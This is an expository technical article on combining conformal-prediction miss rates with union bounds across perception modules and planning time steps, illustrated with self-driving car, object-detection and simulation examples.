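# Union bounds for combining conformal miscoverage across modules and time steps

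## Prediction sets, miss rates and the union bound

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching a margin of error to the output of any predictive model. It returns a set of values, such as a few possible labels, an interval or a region on a map, instead of a single value. Under a mild assumption about the data, this prediction set contains the true value at a rate that the user chooses in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and researchers have since applied it to robots and self-driving cars, among other uses. The basic guarantee applies to one prediction at a time, but a machine that acts on many predictions needs a guarantee for all of them together. This usually comes from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several errors occurring is at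 most the sum of their separate chances.

As a self-driving car approaches a crossing, a detector finds a pedestrian in the camera image, a tracker follows her from frame to frame, and a motion predictor forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds. Each module gives the car's planner a prediction set, which fails to contain the truth (a miss) at most 5% of the time. If the car replans twice a second for half a minute, the run has 60 steps and 180 sets, so a 5% miss rate allows an average of nine misses per run. For safety, though, the designer mainly wants to know what share of runs contain at least one miss.

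### How one prediction set gets its miss rate

Most applied work uses the "split" form of the method, named for splitting the data in two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces it to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. For a chosen miss rate α, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep the other part, the calibration set, out of training. It holds n cases for which the true answer is known.
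2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that grows as the prediction fits the truth worse. For a pedestrian's position, the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position will do.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. This score is the threshold, q.
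5. For a new case, return every value whose score would be at most q.

When the score is distance, the last step gives a disc of radius q around the predicted position. The split matters because a model usually fits its training data better than fresh data, so using training errors would make q too small.

Suppose a motion predictor's errors on 19 calibration cases, sorted and in metres, are 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.86 and 1.30. For a miss rate of 10%, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the eighteenth error is 0.86. The prediction set for the next pedestrian is a disc of radius 0.86 metres. For a miss rate of 5%, the rank is 19 and the radius grows to 1.30 metres.

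The 10% miss rate follows from ranking the new pedestrian's error, which nobody knows yet, among the 19 old ones. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest), leaving ties aside. It is at most 0.86 exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability that the set contains the truth, called the coverage, is k/(n + 1) without ties. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the coverage is never below 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. Without ties, the rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) proves both the lower and upper bounds.

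This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad predictor has large calibration errors and so gets a large disc, but the disc covers the truth just as often. With n calibration cases, however, a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) is of no practical use. For example, with 19 cases and a miss rate of 1%, the formula requires the twentieth of 19 scores, which does not exist. The standard convention, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) state in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, is then to make the threshold infinite and return every possible value.

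Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards drawn from a shuffled deck without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw changes the odds for the next. The condition fails when the new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration data. For example, a team that calibrates on daytime crossings and deploys at night can't rely on its 90% coverage guarantee. The condition also generally fails for successive moments of one pedestrian's walk, because their order carries information. For such data, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) aims for a weaker guarantee, coverage of 1 − α − η instead of 1 − α, where η allows for the departure from exchangeability. A union bound then has to add up these allowances as well as the miss rates.

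The coverage is also an average over both new pedestrians and all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. If the 19 calibration cases happen to be easy, q is too small and every later pedestrian has a higher risk of a miss. Marques F. (2023) shows in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that the hits and misses of later cases against one shared threshold are exchangeable. They are not independent, which matters below for one of the two ways of combining them.

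### Adding the miss rates

Let A₁, …, A_K be any K events; here A_i is the event that the i-th prediction set misses. The union bound, which mathematicians also call Boole's inequality, is

P(at least one of A₁, …, A_K occurs) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_K).

To prove the bound, let N be the number of these events that occur. The probability that at least one occurs is P(N ≥ 1), which is at most the expected value E[N] because N is never negative and is at least 1 whenever any of the events occurs. E[N] equals P(A₁) + … + P(A_K).

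The union bound holds even when the events are dependent, because averages add up however the quantities depend on one another. If two sets each miss 5% of the time, at least one misses in 5% of cases when they always miss together and in 10% when they never miss together. The bound gives 10% either way, and it is valid for every pattern in between, even unanticipated ones. This is its main advantage for a system whose modules share cameras, training data and weather. However, the true risk can be well below the sum, depending on how much the misses overlap.

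The union bound requires only that each miss rate in the sum is valid. Ensuring this takes some care in a run with many steps, because the steps of one run are not exchangeable with each other. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) treats whole runs as the cases. It calibrates the threshold for the seventh step, for example, on the seventh steps of earlier, independent runs, which makes that step's miss rate valid.

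When all K events have the same miss rate α, the union bound is Kα. This bound quickly reaches 1 as K grows, and a bound of 1 or more is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

| Miss rate per set | 3 sets | 20 sets | 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1 |

At a single planning step, the car's three modules each have a miss rate of at most 5%, so the union bound on the chance of any miss is 15%. Over the whole run of 180 sets, the miss rates sum to 9. Because this is above 1, the bound gives no information about the share of runs with a miss.

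### Dividing a budget

The designer first fixes a total miss budget for the whole run, again written α, and then gives each of the K sets a miss rate of α/K, so that the rates sum to α. This is called the Bonferroni split. For the car's 180 sets, a total of 5% gives each set a miss rate of about 0.00028, or one in 3,600. Each threshold then has a much higher rank among the calibration scores, which makes the sets larger.

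A tempting alternative is to multiply. If K sets miss independently of each other, each with probability α, then all of them cover the truth with probability (1 − α)^K, and the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − α)^K.

For three sets at 5%, this product rule gives 14.3%, against 15% from the sum. For 20 sets at 5% the gap is larger, 64% against a capped 100%. But the gap nearly vanishes at the low total miss rates people want in practice. To hold ten sets to a total of 5%, the Bonferroni split allows each a miss rate of 0.5%, and the product rule, which assumes independence, allows 0.512%.

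The product rule can also understate the chance of at least one miss. If one module's set misses only pedestrians who suddenly speed up and another's misses only those who suddenly stop, each in 5% of cases, the misses never coincide. The true chance of at least one is then 10%, but the product rule gives 9.75%. The error is small, but it is on the unsafe side, so the guarantee fails. When misses tend to occur together, as when a dark coat defeats the detector and then the tracker, the product rule is too pessimistic. It is provably a valid upper limit under some forms of positive dependence. A designer who wants to use it has to establish either independence or one of those forms, which is hard for modules chained together in one car.

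The product rule still gives a valid lower bound in one practical case where the misses are dependent. Suppose that K new cases, such as K different pedestrians on different days, are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration data, and that the team judges all of them against one threshold. The misses are dependent because they share that threshold, which varies with the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the probability of covering all K is still at least (1 − α)^K. With the 19 errors above, the first new pedestrian's error is within 0.86 metres with probability 18/20. If it is, 19 of the 20 known errors are at or below the threshold, and the same ranking argument gives the second pedestrian a probability of 19/21. The product is 0.814, slightly above 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. As the calibration set grows, the joint probability approaches (1 − α)^K, provided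 that the scores have a smooth enough distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that for independent cases it is not possible to do much better than the union bound. Their result does not carry over to the steps of a single run, where the misses may overlap heavily.

### From coverage to safety

Joint coverage is the event that every prediction set in a run contains its true value. If the K sets have miss rates α₁, …, α_K, then by the union bound at least one set misses with probability at most α₁ + … + α_K, so joint coverage has probability at least 1 − (α₁ + … + α_K). With a Bonferroni split, this lower bound is 1 − α.

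Joint coverage concerns predictions, so turning it into a guarantee against collisions requires a planner that is safe whenever every set covers the truth. Lindemann and colleagues build such a planner for a vehicle among pedestrians. Suppose the car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian. The planner knows only her predicted position and the radius q of the disc around it, so it keeps the car at least 0.5 + q from the predicted position. If the disc covers her true position, she is at most q from the predicted position, and by the triangle inequality the car is at least (0.5 + q) − q = 0.5 metres from her. With the 0.86-metre disc of the example, the car stays at least 1.36 metres from the predicted position. The same reasoning works for other safety conditions if the quantity that must stay above zero changes by at most a fixed amount L for each metre of error in the pedestrian's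 position; the margin is then L × q.

Now apply this at every step of the run. If the car ever comes too close, then at some step the disc must have missed. The runs with a violation are therefore a subset of the runs with at least one miss, which gives

P(violation in the run) ≤ P(at least one miss) ≤ sum of the miss rates.

Lindemann and colleagues accept a failure probability of δ for a run of T steps and give each step a miss rate of δ/T. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss during the run is at most δ. Geometry alone shows that the car keeps its distance throughout the run if there are no misses. Together, these results prove that the car keeps its distance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

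The proof requires two conditions. First, the planner must find a permissible plan at every step, which it cannot do if the discs grow until they fill the crossing. Second, the car's movements must not change how the pedestrians behave. A pedestrian who steps out because the car slowed down no longer walks like those in the calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such reactions, and they treat the second condition as approximately true for a car that drives conservatively.

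They tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. They used 1,500 simulated runs for calibration and accepted a failure probability of 5%. The car broke the safety condition in one of 100 test runs. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks, because the experiment departed from the conditions of the proof in three ways. The runs lasted 60 planning steps, but the team divided the 5% by 30 because 1,500 calibration runs were too few for a finer split. They also used the smallest radius found across the run for each look-ahead time, and they let the planner relax the distance condition when the simulated car did not move as the planning model predicted. One violation in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%, by the usual one-sided 95% limit.

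A miss does not always lead to a violation. The pedestrian may step outside her disc on the side away from the car, or while the car is still 20 metres away, without any violation occurring. Since every violation does require a miss, the sum of the miss rates is an upper bound on the violation rate. The actual rate may be much lower, but the bound alone does not show by how much.

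## Adding miss rates across perception modules

The union bound works with any valid miss rates, but valid rates are harder to obtain in a chain of modules because each module works on the previous one's output. The tracker estimates the pedestrian's position from the detector's boxes, and the motion predictor starts its forecast from that estimate. Teams may calibrate the modules one at a time, for example when the modules come from different suppliers. Whether the miss rates then add depends on the inputs each module received during calibration and the inputs it receives on the road.

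Suppose a perception system has two modules, a tracker and a predictor. Let X be a pedestrian's true position now, x̂ the tracker's estimate of it, and Y her true position one second later. The tracker returns a set C₁ that misses X at a rate of at most α₁. The predictor accepts any position x and returns a set C₂(x) that misses Y at a rate of at most α₂ on the kind of input used in its calibration. The designer can connect the two modules by joint checking, plugging in or merging.

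### Three ways to connect two modules

In joint checking, the team freezes the tracker, runs it on a set of recorded drives and feeds its estimates to the predictor. The team then compares both outputs with the truth on those same drives, C₁ with X and C₂(x̂) with Y, and sets both thresholds from the errors. If a new drive is exchangeable with the recorded ones, both miss rates hold for it, and the union bound gives

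P(X ∉ C₁ or Y ∉ C₂(x̂)) ≤ α₁ + α₂.

The tracker's mistakes are already part of the predictor's calibration errors. A planner that uses only the forecast can therefore rely on α₂ alone. The sum matters only if the planner also uses C₁, for instance to brake for where the pedestrian is standing now. But the calibration is valid only for this tracker. When the supplier updates the tracker, the predictor's inputs change and the team has to recalibrate the predictor.

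Plugging the tracker's estimate x̂ into the predictor avoids that dependence, but the sum of the two modules' miss rates then need not bound the forecast's miss rate. The predictor's supplier calibrates it on true positions, which guarantees P(Y ∉ C₂(X)) ≤ α₂, but the planner receives C₂(x̂). Suppose the tracker's estimate is always between 0.3 and 0.5 metres off and C₁ is a disc of radius 0.5 metres around it, so C₁ never misses. Suppose also that the predictor adds a typical one-second step to its input, and that the result is never more than 0.1 metres wrong when the input is the true position. Its disc of radius 0.1 metres then never misses in calibration. On the road, the forecast starts at least 0.3 metres from the true position, and the predictor's own error can cancel at most 0.1 metres of that. The centre of the disc is therefore at least 0.2 metres from Y, so the forecast misses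 every time even though the two miss rates sum to 0.

Merging repairs this. The car runs the predictor on every position in the tracker's set and keeps every outcome that any of these runs allows:

C = the union of C₂(x) over all x in C₁.

If the tracker has not missed, one of the positions in C₁ is the true one. So if X is in C₁ and Y is in C₂(X), then Y is in C. It follows that Y can lie outside C only if X ∉ C₁ or Y ∉ C₂(X), and the union bound gives

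P(Y ∉ C) ≤ P(X ∉ C₁) + P(Y ∉ C₂(X)) ≤ α₁ + α₂.

The proof uses the predictor's guarantee only for its run on the true position, the case the supplier calibrated, and it doesn't require knowing which run that is. In the example, the merged set is a disc of radius 0.6 metres, and it never misses. If a detector is added at the front of the chain, the same argument gives a bound of 15% for three modules at 5% each. This bound is for the forecast alone, which joint checking would have covered at 5%, so calibrating the modules separately adds ten points.

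### How merged sets grow

Merging also makes the sets larger. If the sets are lists, their lengths multiply. Suppose the detector leaves 3 possible boxes, the tracker leaves 4 possible links for each box, and the predictor leaves 5 possible manoeuvres for each link. The merged forecast can contain up to 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 possibilities, or fewer if some coincide.

For positions, the growth depends on how sensitive the output is to the input. If moving the input by one metre moves the forecast by at most L metres, then a tracker disc of radius q₁ and a predictor disc of radius q₂ combine into a set that fits inside a disc of radius q₂ + L × q₁. In the example above, L is 1. A predictor that assumes constant speed and direction is much more sensitive. Given two positions half a second apart, it forecasts three seconds ahead by adding the last step six more times, so its forecast is 7 times the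 latest position minus 6 times the earlier one. If each position can be off by 0.3 metres, the forecast can be off by 13 × 0.3 = 3.9 metres when the errors point in opposite directions, more than the width of a typical traffic lane. Both positions also have to lie in their sets, so the tracker's miss rate enters the sum twice.

Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) extend merging to whole programs in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*. They replace each prediction set with a simple summary, such as an interval for a coordinate or a flag for a detection that may not be real, and compute every output a program step could return for the values in that summary. In their example, a program counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a photograph. The true count is 2, but the detector finds only 1. The prediction set for that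 strip holds one certain person and two uncertain ones, so the program returns a count of 1 to 3, which includes the true count.

Ramalingam and colleagues warn that the merged sets may become very large in larger programs. If the whole program is available in advance, they can also calibrate a set directly on its final answer and keep only the values that are in both this set and the merged set. In this example, the direct set is 0 to 2, which leaves 1 and 2. Either set may miss the true answer, so their miss rates must add up to no more than the total budget. The researchers report that the sets met the target coverage and were of reasonable size in tests on handwritten digits and photographs.

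The same intersection arises when a camera and a laser scanner each return a set for one pedestrian and the planner keeps the overlap. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) use it to save computing time. A fast conformal method discards unlikely labels, and a slower one examines the rest. The two sets again split one total allowed miss rate. In their experiments the fast method's set gets only 0.5%, which leaves nearly all of the total for the slower method's set.

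### Counting the terms

A team has to count the possible misses before dividing a miscoverage budget among them, and a chain of three modules produces far more than three. A box in an image has four edges, so a team that calibrates a separate interval for each edge's position has four possible misses per box. The table gives a plausible count for one planning step with forecasts for six future moments.

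| Sets at one planning step | One pedestrian | Ten pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Box coordinates | 4 | 40 |
| Class label | 1 | 10 |
| Link to the previous frame | 1 | 10 |
| Forecast positions | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 120 |

With a miss rate of 5% per set, the sum over the 120 sets for ten pedestrians is 6, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A Bonferroni split of a 5% total miss rate leaves each set about 0.04%. The designer can reduce the number of sets by giving each box a single score, such as its largest coordinate error, which turns four miss events into one. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu cite earlier work that uses Bonferroni corrections for label-dependent guarantees in object detection.

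The number of objects also varies between images, and the miss rate per object differs from the miss rate per image. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians and images show four on average, it misses an average of 0.2 pedestrians per image. By the union bound, it may then miss at least one pedestrian in up to 20% of images.

### Two perception systems

*Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2022) applies merging to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that works in three stages. The proposal stage marks regions that may hold an object, the presence stage predicts whether a region contains a given class, such as a person, and the location stage draws the box. Li and colleagues calibrate the presence and location stages on true regions, then run them on every region in the proposal set. Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that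 with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most ε. Their theorems add both ε and δ across the stages.

Li and colleagues tested the detector on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and allowed miss rates of 3% for proposals, 1% for presence and 6% for location. The merged sets missed in 9.7% of test cases, which they compare with a target of 20%. Their theorems give a tighter bound of 13%, because they count the proposal rate twice, once with presence and once with location. A proposal miss is a single event, so its rate can be counted once, which lowers the bound to 10%. The observed 9.7% is almost as large, which suggests that adding the rates overestimated the total miss rate only slightly in this experiment.

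The 9.7% is a rate per object. The 2,476 calibration images supplied 6,565 examples for the proposal stage, or about 2.7 per image. If the test images were similar, an average image had about 0.26 misses, so up to 26% of images may have had at least one. The detector's miss rate also has a floor, because the proposal stage returns a finite number of regions and overlooks some objects even when the team keeps every region. Li and colleagues point out that more calibration data does not lower this floor. Dividing the budget differently does not lower it either.

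For tracking, they calibrated a set of links, each connecting a box in one frame to a box in the next. They used MOT17, a collection of pedestrian videos, calibrating on the first half of each video and testing on the second. The detector's allowance was 20% throughout. The last column is their average false-positive rate, which behaves like the share of returned links that are wrong. For example, a rule that always returns the five best candidates gets 80%.

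| Allowance for links | Sum with the detector's 20% | Observed miss rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.0% | 13.6% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 2.3% | 74% |

All three observed rates are below the sum, but they vary oddly. Between the top and bottom rows, the allowance for links changes by less than one percentage point, while the observed rate falls by more than eleven. A box that the detector missed always breaks the link, so if the detection sets were the same in every row, the detector can account for at most 2.3 points. The link stage must then have missed in more than 11% of cases in the top row, over ten times its allowance. A likely reason is that the merging was only approximate. Li and colleagues treat a predicted box as the true one if the overlap is more than a quarter of the area that the two boxes cover together, so the link stage was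 calibrated on true boxes but ran on roughly correct ones. This is a milder form of the plugging-in problem, and the detector's unused allowance was large enough to keep the total below the sum.

A link joins boxes in two frames, so a plain union bound would count the detector's 20% miss rate twice and give 41% in the top row, unless the detector's rate already refers to pairs of frames. Testing on the second half of the same videos also gives little evidence about miss rates on a new street.

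Yang, Pappas and colleagues avoid adding miss rates across modules in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023) by calibrating the whole path from sensor to position as one module. They test this on a simulated one-tenth-scale race car that estimates its position from 64 noisy laser distance readings. They calibrate the position error at each point of a grid, take the largest radius and add a margin for positions between grid points. For a miss rate of 25%, the radius is 0.34 metres in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. In 100 simulated runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe in 93%, compared with 16% for a controller that treated the estimate as exact.

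Yang and colleagues multiply coverages over time, where a union bound would add miss rates. They prove that the car stays safe for m control intervals with probability at least (1 − α)^m. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Zhenpeng Li, 2026) gives the general condition for multiplying, which is that each step's miss rate must stay within its limit even given that no earlier step has missed. The race car meets this condition because its radius holds at every position and the simulated noise is drawn independently for each reading. On a real car, a dirty sensor could spoil many readings in a row and violate the condition.

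The guarantee is still weak. At 25% per interval, the lower bound on the probability of safety is 24% after five intervals. The published radius, safety margin and speed limits imply a new interval about every 0.007 seconds, or more than 4,000 in a run, so the guaranteed probability of safety is practically zero. The theorem therefore does not account for the 93%, which is purely empirical. The radius is also as large as the worst position in the workspace requires. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this conservatism with conformal bounds that depend on the system's state, on the grounds that perception error does not always vary with time.

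### The average system and the deployed one

The ordinary conformal guarantee, which Ramalingam and colleagues also use, holds on average over possible calibration sets. The car has only one calibration set, which fixes its threshold and therefore its true miss rate, V. V is unknown, but its distribution follows from the size of the calibration set and the rank of the threshold.

Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, gives the law for n independent calibration scores from a continuous distribution. If the threshold is the score at rank k, then V follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. To see why, consider the worst scores that the module can produce, those that make up a share ε of all cases. V exceeds ε exactly when at most n − k of the calibration scores fall in this group. Each score falls there with probability ε, independently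 of the others, so their number has a binomial distribution and

P(V > ε) = Σ (n choose i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, n − k.

The mean of V is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), the average miss rate of the ordinary guarantee. The next table applies the formula to a target miss rate of 10%.

| Calibration cases | Rank of threshold | Chance that V exceeds 10% | Chance that V exceeds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
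| 19 | 18 | 42% | 20% |
| 99 | 90 | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | 900 | 49% | below 0.01% |

More calibration data reduces how far the deployed system exceeds its target miss rate, but does not make exceeding it less likely. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu similarly warn that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get about 85% when the calibration set is small.

A team that wants a guarantee for its own car can choose a higher rank, so that V is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the ordinary rule uses the score at rank 951, and V exceeds 5% for about 48% of calibration sets. Using rank 966 instead reduces that share to below 1% but makes the prediction sets larger.

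Calafiore shows how to combine several guarantees of this kind. Let V₁, …, V_K be the true miss rates of K prediction sets, given the calibration data. If each Vᵢ is at most εᵢ with probability at least 1 − δᵢ, then with probability at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δ_K) over the calibration data,

P(at least one set misses, given the calibration data) ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_K.

The proof uses the union bound twice. For each set, the calibration data makes Vᵢ exceed εᵢ with probability at most δᵢ, so the probability that this happens for at least one set is at most the sum of the δᵢ. If it happens for none of them, the second union bound shows that the probability of any miss, given the calibration data, is at most V₁ + … + V_K, which is at most the sum of the εᵢ.

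For three modules with ε = 5% and δ = 1% each, the chance of any miss is therefore at most 15%, with confidence of at least 97%. The modules do not have to be independent, which matters if the team calibrates all three on the same recordings, because a batch of easy drives can make all three thresholds too small at once. Calafiore also gives a multiplicative version for independent errors, but it tightens the bound here as little as the product rule does for ordinary miss rates.

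The rule applies to joint checking, where each V refers to the module as it runs. The PAC theorems of Li and colleagues are the counterpart for merging. In both, the confidence shortfalls add up just as the miss rates do. With a shortfall of δ = 1% for each of the 120 sets in the earlier table, the total is 120%, so the bound guarantees no confidence at all. However, reducing δ takes far fewer extra calibration cases than reducing ε. If the threshold is the largest calibration score, the formula above reduces to P(V > ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ. Then ε = 5% and δ = 1% require 90 calibration cases. Cutting δ by a factor of 100 raises this to 180, while cutting ε by the same factor raises it to about 9,200.

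### When the added rates are wrong

All of these sums assume that the cases on the road resemble the calibration cases. Zhenpeng Li tested this assumption on software that detects network intrusions, in which a language model first classifies the traffic and then names the variant of the attack. With a target total miss rate of 10%, and calibration and test data from the same source, the prediction sets from both steps contained the truth in 92.7% of cases on average across 12 configurations of models and data. Li then ran classifiers calibrated on one dataset on the real traffic of another. The classification step alone had a miss rate of 100% in all 12 combinations, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time.

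A classifier can be mostly right while its prediction sets miss the correct label every time, because the sets depend on its confidence. Suppose that on familiar traffic the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.95 in nearly all calibration cases, so the threshold excludes any label with a lower probability. If the model is less sure on unfamiliar traffic, it may still rank the correct label first, with a probability of 0.7, but the threshold excludes every label and the set is empty. Zhenpeng Li found that between 96% and 100% of the sets in this test were empty.

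The union bound still holds in such a case, but the rates put into it are wrong. If one module in a chain of three misses every time, a designer who adds the nominal rates of 5% still gets 15%. Merging does not help, because running the predictor on every value in an empty set produces another empty set. The system can detect empty sets without knowing the truth, but the planner then has to treat them as a fault, since a car that takes an empty set of pedestrians for an empty road would drive on. The test was extreme, with a complete change of dataset and no images. A milder shift, such as a new camera, might raise the miss rate by less and leave most sets non-empty, so the problem would be harder to notice.

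A robot that steers by its own detections can also cause the shift itself, because it reaches places and viewing angles that the calibration recordings may not contain. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) conformally calibrates object detectors for navigation, with a guarantee that is meant to hold under this kind of shift in the states the robot visits. A rate calibrated this way can go into the sum even though the planner acts on the detector's output.

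## Adding miss rates across time steps

A car that replans twice a second forecasts many future moments at every step, so a run of 60 steps produces far more than 60 prediction sets for a single pedestrian. Before dividing the miss budget, the designer has to know which of these sets the safety argument relies on. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the argument for a replanning car needs only one set per step.

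### One split, two guarantees

Let Y(t) be the pedestrian's position at step t, Ŷ(t|s) the forecast of it made at step s, and q(t|s) the radius of the disc around the forecast. To calibrate q(t|s), Lindemann and colleagues take n recorded runs, give the predictor the first s steps of each, and measure the distance between its forecast for step t and the true position. The usual rank formula then gives a radius with a miss rate of at most δ/T, where δ is the failure probability the designer accepts for a run of T steps.

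By the union bound, any T of these discs include a miss with probability at most T × δ/T = δ. Lindemann and colleagues apply this to two collections of T discs:

- the discs for all forecasts made at the start, Ŷ(1|0), Ŷ(2|0), …, Ŷ(T|0);
- the discs for the one-step-ahead forecasts, Ŷ(1|0), Ŷ(2|1), …, Ŷ(T|T−1).

Kamilė Stankevičiūtė, Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar proved a similar result for the first collection in 2021, but their version excludes neural networks that feed their own forecasts back in as inputs. Lindemann and colleagues allow any predictor and add the second collection, which is the one a replanning car uses.

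To get from coverage to safety, we apply the margin argument from the pedestrian crossing at each step. At step t, the planner accepts a next position only if it satisfies the safety condition around the forecast Ŷ(t+1|t) with a margin of L × q(t+1|t). With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the T one-step discs misses, and the car is then safe at every step.

The sum is valid only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs and the designer fixes T and the miss rate of each step without looking at the new run. Runs can vary in length if T is the longest length allowed, because a step that a run never reaches counts as covered.

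### Which prediction sets to count

A plan fixed at the start and a plan revised at every step both rely on T discs, but the discs are much smaller when the car replans. A replanning car carries out the first move of each plan and then makes a new one, so it depends only on forecasts made half a second ahead, whereas a fixed plan for a 30-second run depends on forecasts up to 30 seconds ahead.

In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) simulated a robot that balances on a ball among obstacles that turn and change speed at random. They forecast each obstacle by assuming constant speed and direction, and the discs grew quickly with the look-ahead time. With a miss rate of 10% per disc, the radius was 1.7 centimetres at the moment of the forecast, 18 centimetres one second ahead and 61 centimetres two and a half seconds ahead.

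A replanning car still looks several steps ahead to avoid driving into a dead end. The discs for later steps shape the plan but are not part of the safety argument, so the designer could give them a higher miss rate without weakening the guarantee. If the argument had to cover every forecast, the count would rise to T(T + 1)/2 over the whole run, because at step s there are T − s forecasts up to the end of the run.

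| What the guarantee relies on | Discs in a run of 60 steps | Miss rate per disc for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts made at the start | 60 | 0.083% |
| One-step-ahead forecasts | 60 | 0.083% |
| All forecasts up to ten steps ahead | 555 | 0.0090% |
| All forecasts to the end of the run | 1,830 | 0.0027% |

The short count for the replanning car holds only if the planner finds a permissible plan at every step. If a share β of runs contains a step without such a plan, the proof does not cover those runs, and the bound on the violation rate becomes δ + β.

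In practice, β can be large. Vu and Nguyen let their planner violate its obstacle constraints at a heavy penalty, and in 30 simulated runs it did so at 329 of 7,200 replanning steps, or about 11 times per run. Their constraints are stricter than a plain distance rule because they also limit how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. However, each of their discs had a 10% miss rate, and a Bonferroni split over the run would make the discs larger and leave less room to plan.

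The car's fallback when planning fails also affects the count. A common fallback is to continue with the previous plan, as Vu and Nguyen do when their solver does not converge. The next move then relies on a two-step-ahead forecast, or on a three-step-ahead forecast after a second failure in a row. Since nobody knows in advance when the solver will fail, a guarantee that includes this fallback has to cover every forecast the car might use, as in the third row of the table.

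### The simulated crowd and the simulated crossing

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. Both used a neural network that forecasts the movements of several pedestrians jointly. The nonconformity score was the largest error among all the pedestrians, so each time step counts as at most one miss, however many pedestrians there are.

The first simulation had three pedestrians from a crowd simulator. The team generated 4,500 runs and used 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. They divided δ = 5% equally among T = 20 steps of an eighth of a second, which allowed each step a miss rate of at most 0.25%. The radius at each step was therefore the fifth-largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. In 498 of the 500 test runs, the true positions at all 20 steps were within the radius of the forecasts made at the start.

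There were two misses in 500 runs, a rate of 0.4% against an allowed 5%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1.3%. Errors that persist from one step to the next would explain much of it, because a run that misses once would then tend to miss several times.

This test concerned only the discs. The team also compared a robot that followed a plan fixed at the start with one that replanned at every step. The cost, which rises with speed and so penalises detours, averaged 414 for the fixed plan and 367 for replanning over the 500 test runs. Both robots had a budget of 20 discs, so the lower cost comes from replanning with more recent and more accurate forecasts.

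The second simulation was the CARLA intersection described earlier, where the car violated the safety condition in one of 100 test runs. The team recorded 2,600 runs, 1,000 for training and 1,500 for calibration. The planner looked ten steps (five seconds) ahead. A plan for the whole run was infeasible from the start.

The departures from the theorem affect the result in different ways.

- Because the team divided δ by 30 for a mission of 60 steps, the miss rates for the full run add up to 10%. The figure to compare with the one violation in 100 runs is therefore 10, although the paper compares it with 5. By the rank formula, 1,500 runs just suffice for δ/60, but each radius would then be the largest of the 1,500 errors, which a single unusual run determines.
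- The smallest radius for each look-ahead time has the promised miss rate only at the point in the run where forecasts are easiest. Using the largest one would have kept the guarantee. The team reports that the radii were similar throughout, so the practical effect may have been small.
- Relaxing the distance condition ensures that the planner always finds a plan, but a plan that breaks the condition has no guarantee.
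- The proof assumes that the car reaches the position it planned. The discs allow only for errors about the pedestrians, not for the mismatch between the simulated car and the planner's simpler vehicle model.

The team also checked the one-step-ahead discs alone. They contained the true position 99.985% of the time, against a required 99.83%, which is roughly one miss in 6,700 forecasts. The 100 test runs contain only about 6,000 steps, so this estimate is based on about one miss, or about four if the team counted each pedestrian separately. If the true miss rate per step is 0.015%, the sum over 60 steps is 0.9%, which is consistent with the single violation in 100 runs.

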